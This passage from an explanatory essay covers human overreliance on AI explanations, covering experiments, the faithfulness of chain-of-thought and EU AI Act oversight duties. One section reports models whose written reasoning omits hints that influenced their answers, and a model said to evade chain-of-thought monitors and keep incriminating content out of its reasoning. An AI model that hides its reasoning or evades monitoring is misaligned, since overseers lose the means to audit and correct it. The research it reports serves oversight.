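| Found the main carbohydrate source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
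| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | | 64% | 48% |

Thinking first reduced overreliance, the usual term in AI research for accepting wrong advice, but it did not improve accuracy over all the meals. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient in about 67% of meals if they thought first, compared with 72% if they saw the explanation immediately. This loss roughly cancelled the gain on meals where the AI was wrong. As in the antibiotic example, the trade-off is worthwhile if errors after bad advice do more harm than errors after good advice.

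Even with these designs, people who used the AI did far worse when it was wrong than people who had no AI. The designs were also less popular. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, much as the most trusting people did worst in the first RoboLeader experiment.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a simpler reason for such results. In many experiments, checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task. For example, a person has to read a beer review to find out whether the highlighted phrases represent it fairly, and can then judge the review without the AI.

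The 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, which was normally right 80% of the time, suggested an exit. The explanation was the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

In hard mazes, with 50 squares to a side, people followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often when the path was highlighted than when they saw the suggestion alone. Highlighting made no clear difference in easy and medium mazes. Written directions were harder to check than a highlighted path and worked no better than no explanation.

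In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody followed a wrong suggestion with this display, but only 15 people used it. People relied on wrong suggestions less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In the last of the five studies, people gave up more of their pay to get an explanation when it was easier to follow or the maze was harder.

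So an explanation helps when it lets a person verify the answer at less cost than solving the task. Some algebra makes the condition more exact. Let *S* be the cost of solving the task alone, *V* the cost of checking the AI's answer with the explanation, *r* the probability that the AI is right, and *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer. Assume that a check always finds an error, after which the person has to solve the task anyway. The expected costs are then

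accept without checking: (1 − *r*) × *L*

check: *V* + (1 − *r*) × *S*

solve alone: *S*

Checking the software's answer is better than solving the problem alone if *V* < *r* × *S*, and better than accepting the answer blindly if *V* < (1 − *r*) × (*L* − *S*). Suppose a diagnosis takes ten minutes to work out (*S*) and a wrong one does as much harm as losing an hour (*L*). If the software is right 80% of the time (*r*), a check is worthwhile when it takes less than eight minutes (*V*). If the software is right 99% of the time, blind acceptance does so little harm on average that a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than 30 seconds. A better model therefore needs explanations that people can check much faster. Endsley's conundrum thus arises even without a lapse of attention.

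The calculation also assumes that the person who checks bears the loss. In a hospital, the physician spends the 30 seconds checking but the patient suffers the error, so the physician may check less often than the patient would want. The effect of the 50-cent reward suggests that a larger personal stake would lead physicians to check somewhat more often.

An unbroken path through a maze proves that the AI system chose the right exit, but few explanations in medicine or law prove an answer so completely. Highlighting the word "delicious" in a beer review doesn't prove that the review is positive, since the next sentence may complain about the aftertaste. In a hospital, the closest equivalent to the maze path is an explanation that cites and links to a particular laboratory result. The physician can confirm the result in seconds, although she still has to consider what the explanation left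 out.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models write fluent explanations for almost any answer, including wrong ones. Kim and colleagues tested how such explanations affected 308 people, who answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

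| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so people agreed with unexplained wrong answers more than with unexplained right ones. The relevant comparison is therefore within each column. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

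Sources make an answer easier to check, because a link gives people something to compare it with besides more text from the same model. But people opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had any. Some said that the mere presence of links made the answers more credible. The sources in this experiment were real and relevant, but the presence of links would be a poor reason to believe a model that cites irrelevant pages.

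Adding an explanation to an answer that already has sources raises accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the model is right and lowers it by 8.7 when the model is wrong. On these figures, the explanation raises overall accuracy if the model is right more than about 57% of the time. Most companies presumably hope their models do better than that, so if they judged by overall accuracy they would add the explanation, even though it makes users accept more wrong answers.

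Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers with such contradictions, which are easy to check because both numbers are on the screen. But because only three explanations had them, the questions themselves could explain part of the difference.

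Other flaws are harder to see. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied chain-of-thought explanations, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. Each of their 800 participants saw a picture and a description of a social situation, along with a model's moral verdict and reasoning. The researchers had altered some of the reasoning by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

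| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by comparing a sentence with the picture. To find a missing step, she has to work out what a complete argument would contain, which is close to solving the problem herself. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common flaw in the reasoning of six real models, so readers will most often meet the errors that take the most effort to detect.

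When the model used a confident tone, the odds that people reported an error fell by about 40%, but their trust in the model and agreement with it did not change. These participants were asked directly about errors, so people would probably notice fewer in ordinary use. But moral verdicts have no agreed right answer, and people may examine reasoning about a drug dose more strictly.

Longer or tidier reasoning doesn't necessarily help people evaluate an AI system's output. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested several formats on 50 people. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in a plain chain of thought. With the formats they preferred, they also mistook correct reasoning for errors, and they had high trust but little willingness to verify.

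*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers people judged correct were wrong. It was 41.9% for people who saw the model's full reasoning and 43.6% for those who saw a summary. These rates depend on how often the model was wrong. If half of its answers were wrong, someone who could not tell right answers from wrong ones would score 50%. The rate was lowest for people who saw explanations that gave an answer's strengths and weaknesses. That fits the evidence on omissions, because a list of weaknesses supplies some of what a one-sided explanation leaves out.

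### Does the reasoning reflect what drives the answer?

Faithfulness hardly matters when people are checking single answers, but it matters a great deal when a company reads a model's reasoning to find out what the model is doing, or when a regulator wants to know whether a lender's software has used an applicant's ethnicity.

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then favoured A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave other reasons for the choice. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints to the answer in their questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only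 about a quarter of the time.

Both experiments show that a model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. They are poor evidence of how often this happens in normal work, because a planted hint lets a model answer without going through the steps it writes down. When a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, the written steps are more likely to be part of the calculation. The models tested are also old, and newer ones could be better or worse.

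OpenAI monitors its models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this works less well for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests, it could sometimes evade the monitors.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company reports that Astra generally behaves better than Sol. It found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Still, OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously and that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning. The company has an interest in presenting its product as safe, so its admission of a decline is more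 credible than its reassurances.

Outside experts worry more about the next models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes their alarm at looped Transformers, a design that runs data through the same layers repeatedly and so lets a model do more of its work without written steps. They fear that other companies will take the technique further, until people can't read the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead efforts towards an industry standard.

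If that happens, users could still get explanations, because a model can write a justification after it has produced an answer. A physician could check the claims in the justification against the chart as before, but the hospital would learn even less from the justification about why the software reached its diagnosis.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made transparency and human oversight legal duties for "high-risk" AI, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and credit. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it.

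Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with clear instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known limitations and arrangements for human oversight. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output, but the article does not require an explanation with every answer.

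Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The Act mentions automation bias particularly for systems that provide "information or recommendations" for people's decisions. It therefore treats both kinds of output as a risk and does not recommend one over the other.

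Neither duty applies yet. A Commission proposal published by the Council of the EU gives the original starting dates for high-risk systems as 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Articles 13 and 14 among the duties that the proposal would postpone. According to EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a group that campaigns for digital rights, the final amendment sets these dates:

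| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Many uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 |

EDRi criticises the delay because it leaves people without important safeguards for longer. The delay also gives providers time to test their designs on users, and those that have relied on explanations alone will need that time.

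The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias has the weakest support from experiments. Many students in the space capsule study followed a wrong diagnosis despite warnings, and reminders to check did not help in one of the Australian experiments. Providers therefore can't expect a training slide or an on-screen warning to do much. Buçinca and colleagues did reduce overreliance by changing the order of events. Since Article 14 also calls for suitable interface tools, a provider could use such a design to comply.

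Article 13's requirement is sounder, provided that "appropriately" gets as much weight as "interpret". Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a fluent explanation after every output could make users accept more wrong answers, even though it might seem to more than satisfy the requirement. Links to the underlying records, or a list of points against the answer, would be easier to defend. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how many answers people correctly judge to be right or wrong, and how many wrong answers the model corrects because of their feedback. A provider could use both measures to test its design.

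People need the power to override an output, but they also need a way to tell when to use it. A loan officer with two minutes for each application and no access to the applicant's documents can override any output, but to override the right ones, she needs evidence she can check within those two minutes. Neither article limits how long a check may take.
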